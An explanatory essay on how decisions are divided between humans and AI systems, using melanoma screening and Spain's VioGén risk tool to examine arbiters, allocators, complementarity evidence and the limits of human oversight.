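# Dividing decisions between humans and AI systems, and using a third party when they disagree

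## What it means to divide decisions between a human and an AI system

In human–AI decision-making, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both work on the same decision. This occurs in medicine, hiring, driving and scientific research, and each arrangement needs a rule for what happens when the person and the system reach different answers.

A dermatologist examines a mole and judges it harmless. A diagnostic program analyses a photograph of the same mole and classifies it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the clinic lets the dermatologist decide, the patient goes home. If it biopsies every lesion the program flags, the patient has a piece of skin cut out for testing. The clinic could also call in a second dermatologist. The outcome would then depend on what she sees, and perhaps on whether she knows the other two answers. The same mole can therefore lead to different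 outcomes depending on how the clinic divides the decision. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues use melanoma detection as the running example in their 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*. They write that programs now read skin images well enough to help in large screenings, but that the task is complex and the stakes are high enough that a dermatologist still has a part to play.

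### Decision authority

Decision authority is the right to turn a recommendation into a decision or an action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines it in roughly this way for research teams that include AI agents, and ties it to particular actions. A participant may have permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate, and may have one of these permissions without the others. In the clinic, the program proposes a diagnosis, the dermatologist approves or rejects it, and a surgeon carries out the biopsy. The patient can stop the process by refusing consent. A nurse who notices that the photograph shows the wrong mole can escalate, which means passing the matter to someone with more authority.

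A role's name is a poor guide to which of these powers it carries. Zheng and colleagues point out that a software agent labeled "critic" may find a fault in an experiment but have no power to halt it. They also treat changing the rules as an action that someone must have the authority to take. For example, someone must be authorized to decide that, from next month, the program's melanoma classifications will go straight to biopsy.

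*Atria Dawn* (2026) tried to count these powers separately by recording who proposed and who selected each option in project work that people did with AI. In decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern was for the AI to propose and a human to select (55.4%). Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and AI in 9.2%. The human share was higher for goals and scope (93.4%) and a little lower for acceptance criteria (81.9%). Even among 151 tasks that participants rated infeasible without AI, humans selected the final goal in 144.

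These figures record who took the last step in a decision, but not who else shaped it. Zheng and colleagues separate formal authority from effective influence, because whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the decision maker can steer the result without any right of approval. If an AI system suggests three methods and a researcher picks one, the figures count the choice as hers. Her approval may also be a formality if she has no way to check what she approves.

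### Three forms of cooperation

*How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sorts research on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) by who takes responsibility for the final decision. Its three categories are sequential, triage-based and joint cooperation.

In sequential cooperation, one side advises and the other decides. Usually the model advises, offering the human either a single answer to accept or reject or a short list to choose from. The roles can also be reversed, so that the human gives feedback and the model makes the final decision. Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote that current methods for this reversed arrangement assume the human's feedback is always accurate and that the model should accept it. Under these assumptions, the model has final authority but no grounds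 for overruling the human.

In triage-based cooperation, each case goes to either the human or the model, and whoever receives it decides it alone. The clinic might let the program handle clear photographs of ordinary moles and send the rest to the dermatologist. The disagreement about the mole would then go unnoticed, because only one of them looks at it. The human also has to accept the model's answers on its cases without checking them, and the model receives no corrections.

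In joint cooperation both sides answer and a formula combines the answers, so that the final decision belongs to neither of them alone. The difficulty is that a model typically produces probabilities while a person gives a plain answer. Researchers bridge the gap with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true condition. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the program puts the probability of melanoma at 70%. The dermatologist's answer is "harmless", and her record shows that she gives that answer for 20% of melanomas and 90% of harmless moles. If her errors and the program's are independent once the true condition is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

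P(melanoma, given both answers) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34.

The formula has merged two opinions into one number, but the clinic still has to decide what to do. Harmless is now the more likely diagnosis, but a cautious clinic would still order a biopsy at 34%. Whoever sets the cut-off for a biopsy therefore holds much of the authority that joint cooperation seems to divide equally. Huang and colleagues also note that existing methods work almost only for classification, where the possible answers form a fixed list, and that these methods combine results without letting the two sides talk to each other.

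The idea behind triage is old. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air-traffic control, listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and what machines do better than people, such as routine repetition and fast computation. The approach later got the nickname HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at". Such lists sort tasks by type, which helps when the person and the machine would be doing different things. But the dermatologist and the program are doing the same thing, and the clinic needs to know which of them is more likely to be right about a particular mole, which a general list cannot show. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later separated gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and allowed each stage its own degree of automation. Zheng and colleagues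 take up this scheme.

### The third party and its roles

From here on, a third party means a person, panel, rule or program, other than the human and AI system that are deciding, that settles or helps settle whose decision counts. Third parties differ in when they act and whether they issue a ruling.

| Role | When it acts | Does it settle whose decision counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Allocator | Before either side decides | Yes: it gives the case to one side |
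| Manager | While the task is under way | Yes, for the time being: it moves control between the sides |
| Arbiter | After the two sides have given conflicting answers | Yes: it rules on the case |
| Mediator | While the two sides are trying to agree | No: the two sides must reach agreement themselves |
| Evaluator | Before or after the decision, often over many cases | No: it measures how good each side's decisions are |

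An allocator, a manager, and an arbiter would each handle the mole differently. An allocator might send every photograph with unusual pigment to the dermatologist. This mole has unusual pigment, so she examines the photograph and judges the mole harmless, and the program never classifies it. A manager needs a task that lasts a while, so suppose that the clinic is photographing the patient's whole body and the program is choosing which moles to enlarge. When the images become blurred, the manager gives that choice back to the dermatologist. An arbiter acts only after both "harmless" and "melanoma" have been recorded, and its ruling determines whether the patient has a biopsy or goes home.

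A mediator would ask the dermatologist what she saw at the edge of the mole, show her which part of the photograph most affected the program's output, and ask her to look again. If she doesn't change her mind, another rule has to settle the disagreement. The evaluator may do its work months earlier, comparing both sides' answers with biopsy results for, say, a thousand past moles and finding that the program was right more often on lesions of this type. The clinic may change its rule as a result, but the evaluator has made no decision about this patient.

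A supervisor is not always a third party. In the arrangement that Punzi and colleagues call human oversight, the AI system makes a prediction and the supervisor either accepts it or replaces it with their own, so there are only two parties. A supervisor is a third party if removing them would leave both a human and an AI system working on the decision. If only the AI system would be left, the supervisor is the human decision maker. In peer review, the same person can be in either position. An area chair is the academic who weighs the reviewers' reports on a paper submitted to a conference, and *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) describes the job as a balance between the chair's own expertise and deference to the reviewers' consensus. When reviewers disagree, the chair resembles an arbiter. When an AI tool drafts a recommendation for the chair to accept or reject, the chair is the human decision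 maker, and there is no third party unless someone adds one.

The same test applies on the machine's side. Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of allocator for triage. With a model-based allocator, "refer to the human" is one of the model's possible outputs, alongside "melanoma" and "harmless", so the model that decides cases also picks which cases it will decide. An extra allocator is a separate filter that estimates how uncertain or error-prone the model is on a given case, or how hard the case is, and refers the case to a human when the model's expected performance falls below a threshold. Only the extra allocator counts as a third party here.

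For *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) interviewed nine researchers about a proposed scheme for describing human–AI systems. The scheme recorded who holds control and whether designers fix this in advance or the parties negotiate it as they go. The interviewees most often suggested also recording who decides on the division of control, and when. Holter and El-Assady left out the "who" because, they said, the system itself decides in most existing systems. That description is probably accurate, and it means that the AI side, or the company that built it, often settles how much the AI side gets to decide.

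### What the surveys call open, and what they propose

Several surveys treat the division of authority as an unsolved problem. Huang and colleagues say the field has no standard benchmark for comparing their three forms, so nobody can yet say which gives the best results for the least human labour. Triage saves labour but cuts off the exchange of information, while the other two forms need more human work for an unclear benefit. Vats, Nizam and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* that there is "no single right division of labor", and that the best arrangement varies with what the job involves, how much the user knows about it, how sure the model is and how much harm a mistake could do. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* calls it an open question how to make human–AI decision-making work in high-stakes settings with many parties.

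*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) offers a partial answer, which is to let the task determine the AI's role. It cites evidence that collaboration improved results where humans alone outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI alone outperformed the humans. If that is right, dividing decisions sensibly depends on knowing beforehand which side is better at the task. Neither side is well placed to judge this about itself, which seems to me the best argument for bringing in a third party.

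The two sides are badly placed to judge this about themselves, which is a reason to give the question to somebody else.

The allocator is the most fully specified role in the table. Punzi and colleagues define an "orchestrator" as a function that takes a case and returns 0 to assign it to the machine or 1 to assign it to the human. The aim is to choose this function and the machine's own model together to minimise the machine's losses on the cases it keeps plus the human's losses on the others. *Human Tool* (2026) instead describes a system that breaks a job into subtasks and calls on a human when a subtask needs abilities the AI lacks, information the AI cannot get, or explicit human authorisation for reasons of safety, privacy or ethics. The authorisation condition is a useful addition because it can send a subtask to a human even where the AI would do it better. But the system itself judges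 whether these conditions hold, so it fails the test for a third party.

Proposals for managers are less specific. Vats and colleagues call for "adaptive role-management mechanisms" that hand over control smoothly, and cite examples from driving, where a delegation manager assigns control according to the situation. Holter and El-Assady identify the negotiation of control as a research gap. They say it is hard to fill because designers must still write the terms of the negotiation in advance, most analytical tasks have several conflicting goals, and a fair allocation would have to account for what else each side could be doing with its time.

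*Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) outlines an AI collaborator that would act as a mediator within a care team of clinicians, patients and caregivers. Clinicians and patients would keep final authority. The questions it leaves for later research include how much autonomy such a system should have and whether it would ease or worsen tensions within the team.

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the evaluator, though its third party checked single recommendations and kept no record of performance. The 181 participants rated three fictional job applicants, saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, and rated each applicant again. The experiment measured how far they moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). The average was 0.06 when participants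 received the recommendation alone and 0.33 when they read that an experienced colleague had verified it. A group that could adjust the system's priorities averaged 0.30, but the difference from the first group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The recommendations were scripted and no colleague had verified them, so the experiment shows that people follow advice more when they are told it has been checked, but not that they make better decisions.

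Neither of the main classifications has a category for an arbiter, such as the clinic's second dermatologist, who looks at the mole after the first two answers are in and rules on it. Huang and colleagues restrict their classification to one human and one model and leave larger groups to future work. The three paradigms of Punzi and colleagues are human oversight, assignment by an orchestrator, and a form in which human and machine learn from each other.

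## How much can be gained by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's

An arbiter that has to pick one of two answers makes a difference only when the answers differ. For a yes-or-no question this limits what any arbiter can add, and a simple count gives the limit. Suppose that the dermatologist and the program each judge the same 100 moles, and that biopsies later show who was right. The invented results fall into four cells:

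| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 74 | 6 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 14 | 6 |

The dermatologist classifies 80 moles correctly and the program 88. They disagree on 20, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either side has given it, would score 94. That total includes the 74 moles both got right, the 6 only the dermatologist got right, and the 14 only the program got right. It would still miss the other 6, because both sides gave the same wrong answer and nobody would have called an arbiter.

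An allocator cannot score more than 94 either, because sending a mole to the program amounts to choosing the program's answer in advance. The allocator also has to choose without knowing what the two sides would have answered.

### How good an arbiter has to be

Real arbiters make mistakes. If an arbiter is right in a share q of the 20 disagreements, the clinic gets 74 + 20q moles right. Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) gives 84, which is better than the dermatologist alone but worse than the program alone. The arbiter beats the program only if

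74 + 20q > 88, which means q > 14/20 = 70%.

In general, let a be the share of cases that both sides get right, b the share that only the human gets right, and c the share that only the AI gets right. Accuracy with the arbiter is a + (b + c)q, while the AI alone achieves a + c. The arbiter therefore improves on the AI when

q > c/(b + c).

If the human is the more accurate side, the threshold is b/(b + c) instead.

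An arbiter could reach 70% in the example by siding with the program every time. To improve on the program, it must sometimes overrule it and be right in more than half of those cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an equivalent condition for any method of settling disagreements that leaves agreed answers alone. They also cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a rule using only the two sides' overall accuracy generally cannot beat both of them, so the arbiter needs information about the particular case.

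The program is right in 14 of the 20 disputes, so the arbiter should side with the dermatologist only if the evidence it sees is more than 14/6 (about 2.3) times as likely when she is right as when the program is right. A second dermatologist serving as arbiter might not supply such evidence. One who reasoned exactly like the first would always side with her and be right in 30% of the disputes.

Suppose the clinic buys a better program. The dermatologist and the program are both right on 78 moles, only the dermatologist on 2, only the program on 16, and neither on 4. The dermatologist still scores 80, the program scores 94, and a perfect chooser would score 96. The threshold rises to 16/18, or about 89%, and to justify overruling the program, the evidence must now be more than eight times as likely if the dermatologist is right as if the program is right. An arbiter that is right in 80% of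 disputes would raise the first program's score from 88 to 90 but lower the second's from 94 to 92.4.

The clinic would also get less from each ruling with the second program. The arbitration rate, the share of all cases that go to an arbiter, falls only from 20% to 18%, but a perfect arbiter corrects one of the program's errors for every nine rulings, compared with one for every 3.3 with the first program. No arbiter can add more than b to the AI's score, and b cannot be larger than the AI's error rate, so arbitration can add at most one percentage point if the AI is right 99% of the time.

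### When some errors cost more than others

These sums count all errors equally, but a needless biopsy leaves a small scar, while a missed melanoma can kill. Suppose that, of the first program's 20 disputed moles, the 14 that only the program got right were 2 melanomas that the dermatologist missed and 12 harmless moles that she wanted to biopsy. Suppose also that the 6 that only she got right were 3 melanomas that the program missed and 3 harmless moles that it flagged.

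| Rule for the 20 disputed moles | Right answers | Missed melanomas | Needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the program | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the dermatologist | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Biopsy if either says melanoma | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Always ordering a biopsy gives the right answer in 25% of the disputes, below the 70% threshold. But compared with following the program, it prevents three missed melanomas and adds 12 needless biopsies. It is the best of the three rules if one missed melanoma is worse than four needless biopsies, and it needs no arbiter. When some errors are more harmful than others, an arbiter improves on the AI if the errors it corrects would have done more total harm than the errors it introduces.

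The best arrangement can differ between patients. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2023 analysis by Dai and Singh of when to use AI in a patient's care. For low-risk patients, AI worked best as a gatekeeper that screened them first, which reduced unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, it worked best as a second opinion after the specialist, which reduced missed diagnoses. For some intermediate-risk patients, it was best not to use AI.

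### Evidence on complementarity

Complementarity means that a human and an AI system together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property, so a team qualifies whether it beats its better member by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points. Whether the gain would justify using an arbiter depends on how large it is.

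*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two averages, in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, combinations showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though the gain was estimated from only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

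The biggest difference was between experiments where the human was stronger, in which the combination gained 0.46, and those where the AI was stronger, in which it lost 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so these results concern people who received advice and provide little evidence about independent arbiters.

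*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect the losses to fade. Newer evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is less encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers as the 2024 analysis, used AI agents to find and screen papers and extract their results, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, also allowed a comparison with the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

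The AI agents could have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. They call this a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that have since been replaced. Even so, the new analysis finds the same pattern as the old one, with almost no studies in common.

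It also found better results where humans and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different subtasks. This is weak evidence for allocators. The experiments that divided the labour may have differed from the rest in other ways, and division of labour was one of many factors the researchers tested without correcting for the number of tests.

Some people match or beat the AI when they have its advice, even if the average person does not. In a workplace experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was right 85% of the time and no worker matched it unaided. With its recommendations, 24.7% of workers were right at least 85% of the time. That share fell to 18.5% when a human resources specialist could see how much the workers relied on the AI. The AI and its advice were the same in both conditions, so concern about appearances was enough to reduce the gain.

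*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An increase of 0.1 in AUC was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the margin by which final accuracy exceeded that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Informative confidence would also help an arbiter identify the disputes in which the AI is wrong.

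### Disagreements in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians first made a diagnosis on their own, then saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The published counts record who was right at each stage, so we can use them to fill in the four-cell table with real data. The last three columns below are calculated from those counts.

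| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Perfect chooser | Share of disagreements to get right | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 56% | 49% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 68% | 55% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 52% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 68% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 57% | 56% |
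| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 55% | 58% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 58% | 69% |

A perfect chooser would have been 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the better of the clinicians and the AI in each of the seven studies. The clinicians achieved complementarity in three. In those three, they were initially at least slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI was more accurate. The largest gain was in the spinal X-ray study, which had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. In 26 cases, these clinicians changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, and they were wrong in 16 of them.

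In all four failures, clinicians more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right than gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the knee study, the counts were 238 and 21. These clinicians overruled the AI often, and more than half of their overrulings were wrong, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can't have been the main problem. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different explanation.

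The clinician who gave the first answer also made the final decision, so an arbiter with no answer to defend might have done better. By the standard in the table, such an arbiter would have had to settle between 52% and 68% of disagreements correctly.

### Overlapping information

People who willingly take an AI's advice can still misuse it by treating its answer as independent evidence when it partly rests on things they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, which is called correlation neglect. For example, if the program flags a mole because of its ragged edge, and the dermatologist has already taken the edge into account, she counts the same evidence twice when she treats the flag as independent.

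In the model, the human and the AI each see some of the cues in a common pool and estimate an unknown quantity from them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the AI uses ten cues and the human knows six of them, λ = 0.6. Three other numbers describe how precise each source of information is, where precision is the inverse of variance: τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the human's cues and τ_A for the AI's. The expected squared errors are then

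- human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- human who takes the AI's advice and neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 2λτ_A/T² is the penalty for overlap, and it is zero when the human and the AI share no cues. The following table shows the errors as the AI improves, with τ₀ and τ_H set to 1 and λ set to 0.6.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, neglecting overlap | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
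|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

Advice from the weak AI makes the human who neglects overlap slightly worse. Advice from the AI that equals the human produces complementarity. With the strongest AI, the clinic would do better to let the AI decide alone. A human who allowed for the overlap would do better than either the human or the AI alone in every row. In the model, then, advice becomes harmful and automation preferable because the human double counts.

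Amin and colleagues derive the boundaries between these outcomes. If less than half of the AI's information is redundant (λ < 1/2), advice always improves on the human alone. Above one half, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

which is 0.4 in the example. Once τ_A passes a higher threshold, about 1.21 in the example, the AI alone is best. As overlap grows the two thresholds approach each other, and when λ exceeds

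1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

or 0.75 in the example, advice is never the best arrangement. The human should then decide alone until the AI becomes more accurate, and the AI should decide alone after that.

To choose an arrangement, an allocator or evaluator therefore needs to know how much information the two sides share, as well as which side is more accurate. Amin and colleagues argue that this overlap stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, provided that the systems keep drawing at random on the same pool of information. A new scan or sensor would change it. They leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work, so a clinic cannot yet look up how much its clinicians and AI system overlap. The model also leaves out the most damaging mistake in the failed clinical studies, which was that many clinicians kept their own wrong answer. In the model, humans give the AI's answer full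 weight.

In one of the paper's examples, an arbiter who only chooses between answers misses a patient who should be treated. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the probability of disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is about 83%. Suppose that treatment requires a probability of at least 50%. When both flag a patient, neither would treat on its own evidence, so their decisions agree and the arbiter has no disagreement to settle. Someone who combined the evidence would treat. The limit of 94 in the mole example therefore applies to choosing between finished answers, and combining the evidence behind them can sometimes do better.

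### The missing benchmark

There is still no standard benchmark for the different forms of cooperation, as Huang and colleagues complained, and researchers do not agree on what to measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) lists studies whose measures range from diagnostic sensitivity to scores in the card game Hanabi and radiologists' comments. It proposes a decision tree for choosing measures according to whether the human leads, the AI leads or the two share the work. This may help a single project, but it makes different arrangements harder to compare.

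*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, found 16 studies that report the accuracy of final decisions. Only five report accuracy in the cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. For yes-or-no questions, that accuracy is q, which is needed to judge whether an arbiter could do better.

Two new benchmarks do not show whether a clinic should use triage, advice or an arbiter. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had people solve a puzzle with an AI to test how well the two built a shared understanding. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) uses a simulated analyst whose behaviour its designers chose without fitting it to human data, and a study with real people has yet to be done.

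Comparing results across existing studies does not solve the problem, because the same third party can improve results in one and worsen them in another. An arbiter that settles 75% of disagreements correctly improves on the first program in the mole example, which has a threshold of 70%, but does worse than the second, which has a threshold of 89%. Most arrangements have also had little testing. Of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, only three assigned separate subtasks to humans and AI in advance. To find out which form of cooperation is best for a given task, researchers would have to try several on the same cases, with the same people and AI system, and count the hours of human work each one takes.

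## What happens when the human or the AI has the final say

A clinic can do without a third party by giving either the dermatologist or the program the final say on every mole. Designers usually choose the human, as in nearly all the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis. This seems safer because people can correct the program's mistakes, but whether they do depends on how they use its advice and how much control they actually have.

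### Over-reliance, under-reliance and empty approval

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Automation bias leads to over-reliance. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, and even experienced radiologists were affected.

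Relying too little on AI can do as much damage as relying on it too much. In the knee study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, the clinicians' main mistake was keeping their wrong answers when the AI was right. A clinic that looks for only one of these errors may make the other worse. Warning staff that the program makes mistakes might help the radiologists, but it would give the knee specialists another reason to ignore good advice.

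People may also approve a recommendation they don't believe. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the right to change the category. But according to the EDPS report, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers in those offices might have kept a category they thought was wrong.

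### Formal authority and effective influence

The Polish advisers had formal authority but little influence over the result. Zheng and colleagues support this distinction by citing a 1997 paper on companies by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a manager with the right to decide may follow a better-informed subordinate. They also cite the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up for a decision.

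A screening program can in effect have the final say on some cases even when a human may overrule it. Suppose it sorts 1,000 photographs of moles and passes 200 to a dermatologist, who may overrule it on any of them. Whoever set the program's cut-off has in effect decided the other 800 cases. If 5 of those are melanomas, the dermatologist cannot correct the mistakes because she never sees the photographs, and the mistakes will not appear in her record.

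Zheng and colleagues count human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule or escalate the recommendation. The dermatologist meets this standard for the 200 photographs. She would need at least the right to ask to see some of the others to meet it for the rest.

An official score presented as evidence can also influence the person who has the final say. Police in the Basque Country use a 20-question form, EPV-R, to score the risk of serious violence by a partner. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that the result goes to the judge as evidence in every case. The judge can decide otherwise, but must then weigh her own opinion against a score the police have already endorsed.

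### VioGén and the 95% figure

The rest of Spain except Catalonia uses a system called VioGén to estimate whether a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. A police officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each risk indicator (35 in the 2019 version) as present or absent. The program adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total into one of five levels, from no appreciable risk to extreme risk. The level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to a guard at her house. The officer may raise the level but cannot lower it.

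The officer has the final say in each woman's case, but the developers had already influenced how many women would qualify for stronger protection when they chose the cut-offs between risk levels. In an earlier version, a total score above 21.886 meant medium risk. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the developers chose the cut-offs partly to keep dangerous cases out of the lowest level and partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available for protecting them. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels.

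In 95% of cases, officers reportedly kept VioGén's risk level. Eticas, which audits algorithms, took this figure from a 2014 study and had no access to the interior ministry's data, though later writers, including EDPS, present it as a finding of Eticas's external audit. The figure also describes an old version of the system. Spain introduced VioGén 2 in October 2024 and a new operating protocol in July 2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025).

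*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) attributes the officers' behaviour to automation bias, and Eticas concludes that they were delegating their judgment to the system. EDPS, more cautiously, allows that such high agreement may reflect trust. High agreement is consistent with either explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose the program assigns levels to 1,000 women and 50 of the levels are too low.

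| Officers | Levels kept | Low levels corrected | Other levels raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every case well | 950 | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Raise 50 levels at random | 950 | 2 or 3 of 50 | 47 or 48 |

Both groups keep 95% of the levels, but the careless group gives too little protection to nearly all the women who are in danger. The count is also harder to interpret because officers can't lower a level. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to keep it, and her disagreement is recorded as acceptance.

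To tell whether officers trust the program or rubber-stamp its answers, Spain would need to know what they thought before they saw those answers. If their own levels matched the program's in 94% of cases, they would rarely be deferring to it. If they matched in only 70%, then in at least 25 of every 30 disagreements the officers either gave way or wanted a lower level and could not choose it. Workload records would also help, because Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the program more when the pandemic increased their work. If that is right, the extra agreement probably came from having less time to check, since a heavier workload does not make the program more accurate.

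Whether officers were right to agree is harder to establish. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that a 2017 study by the system's own team found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 for distinguishing women whom the man attacked again from those he did not. This is better than chance (0.5), but it doesn't show whether officers could have spotted the program's mistakes.

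The record on killings is worse. AlgorithmWatch also describes a leaked document from 2014, according to which 14 of the 15 women (93%) killed that year by men they had reported were at the two lowest risk levels. In 2015, the earliest year in the audit's figures, about 94% of all active cases were at those levels. On these numbers, the levels had almost no value for predicting killings, although 15 deaths are few, and police protection may have saved some women at the higher levels. One of the system's advisers replies that VioGén is meant to predict new assaults, and that killings are too rare to judge it by.

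Protecting a woman makes it harder to check later whether her risk level was right. If an officer raises the level, the police guard her house, and no attack follows, the officer's good decision looks like a false alarm. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that data for tools of this kind usually leave out police interventions, so a woman the police protected successfully appears to have been at low risk. Researchers therefore need records of the protection given as well as of later violence. They cannot ethically leave one group of women unprotected for comparison, but they could vary whether officers record their own level before or after seeing the program's. Outside researchers would need the ministry's cooperation for any of this. As of 2024 the government had refused to open the algorithm to outside audit, according to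 The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

EDPS disputes twelve common assumptions about people who supervise automated decisions, and illustrates each with a case. It groups them into assumptions about the technology (the first two below), the interaction between person and machine (the next seven) and the person's behaviour (the last three).

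| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky (2016) |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious illness, including heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Wrong suggestions made the 27 radiologists less accurate |
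| A decision with a human supervisor is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's forecast of reoffending |
| The human has the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set UK exam grades in 2020 |
| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| The human has the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and clear rules |
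| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices of antidepressant |
| Oversight makes up for a defective system | Many doctors lacked the time or information to challenge unsafe cancer treatments that IBM's Watson proposed |
| The human knows what to do | Basque judges and police often had too little training to interpret the risk score |
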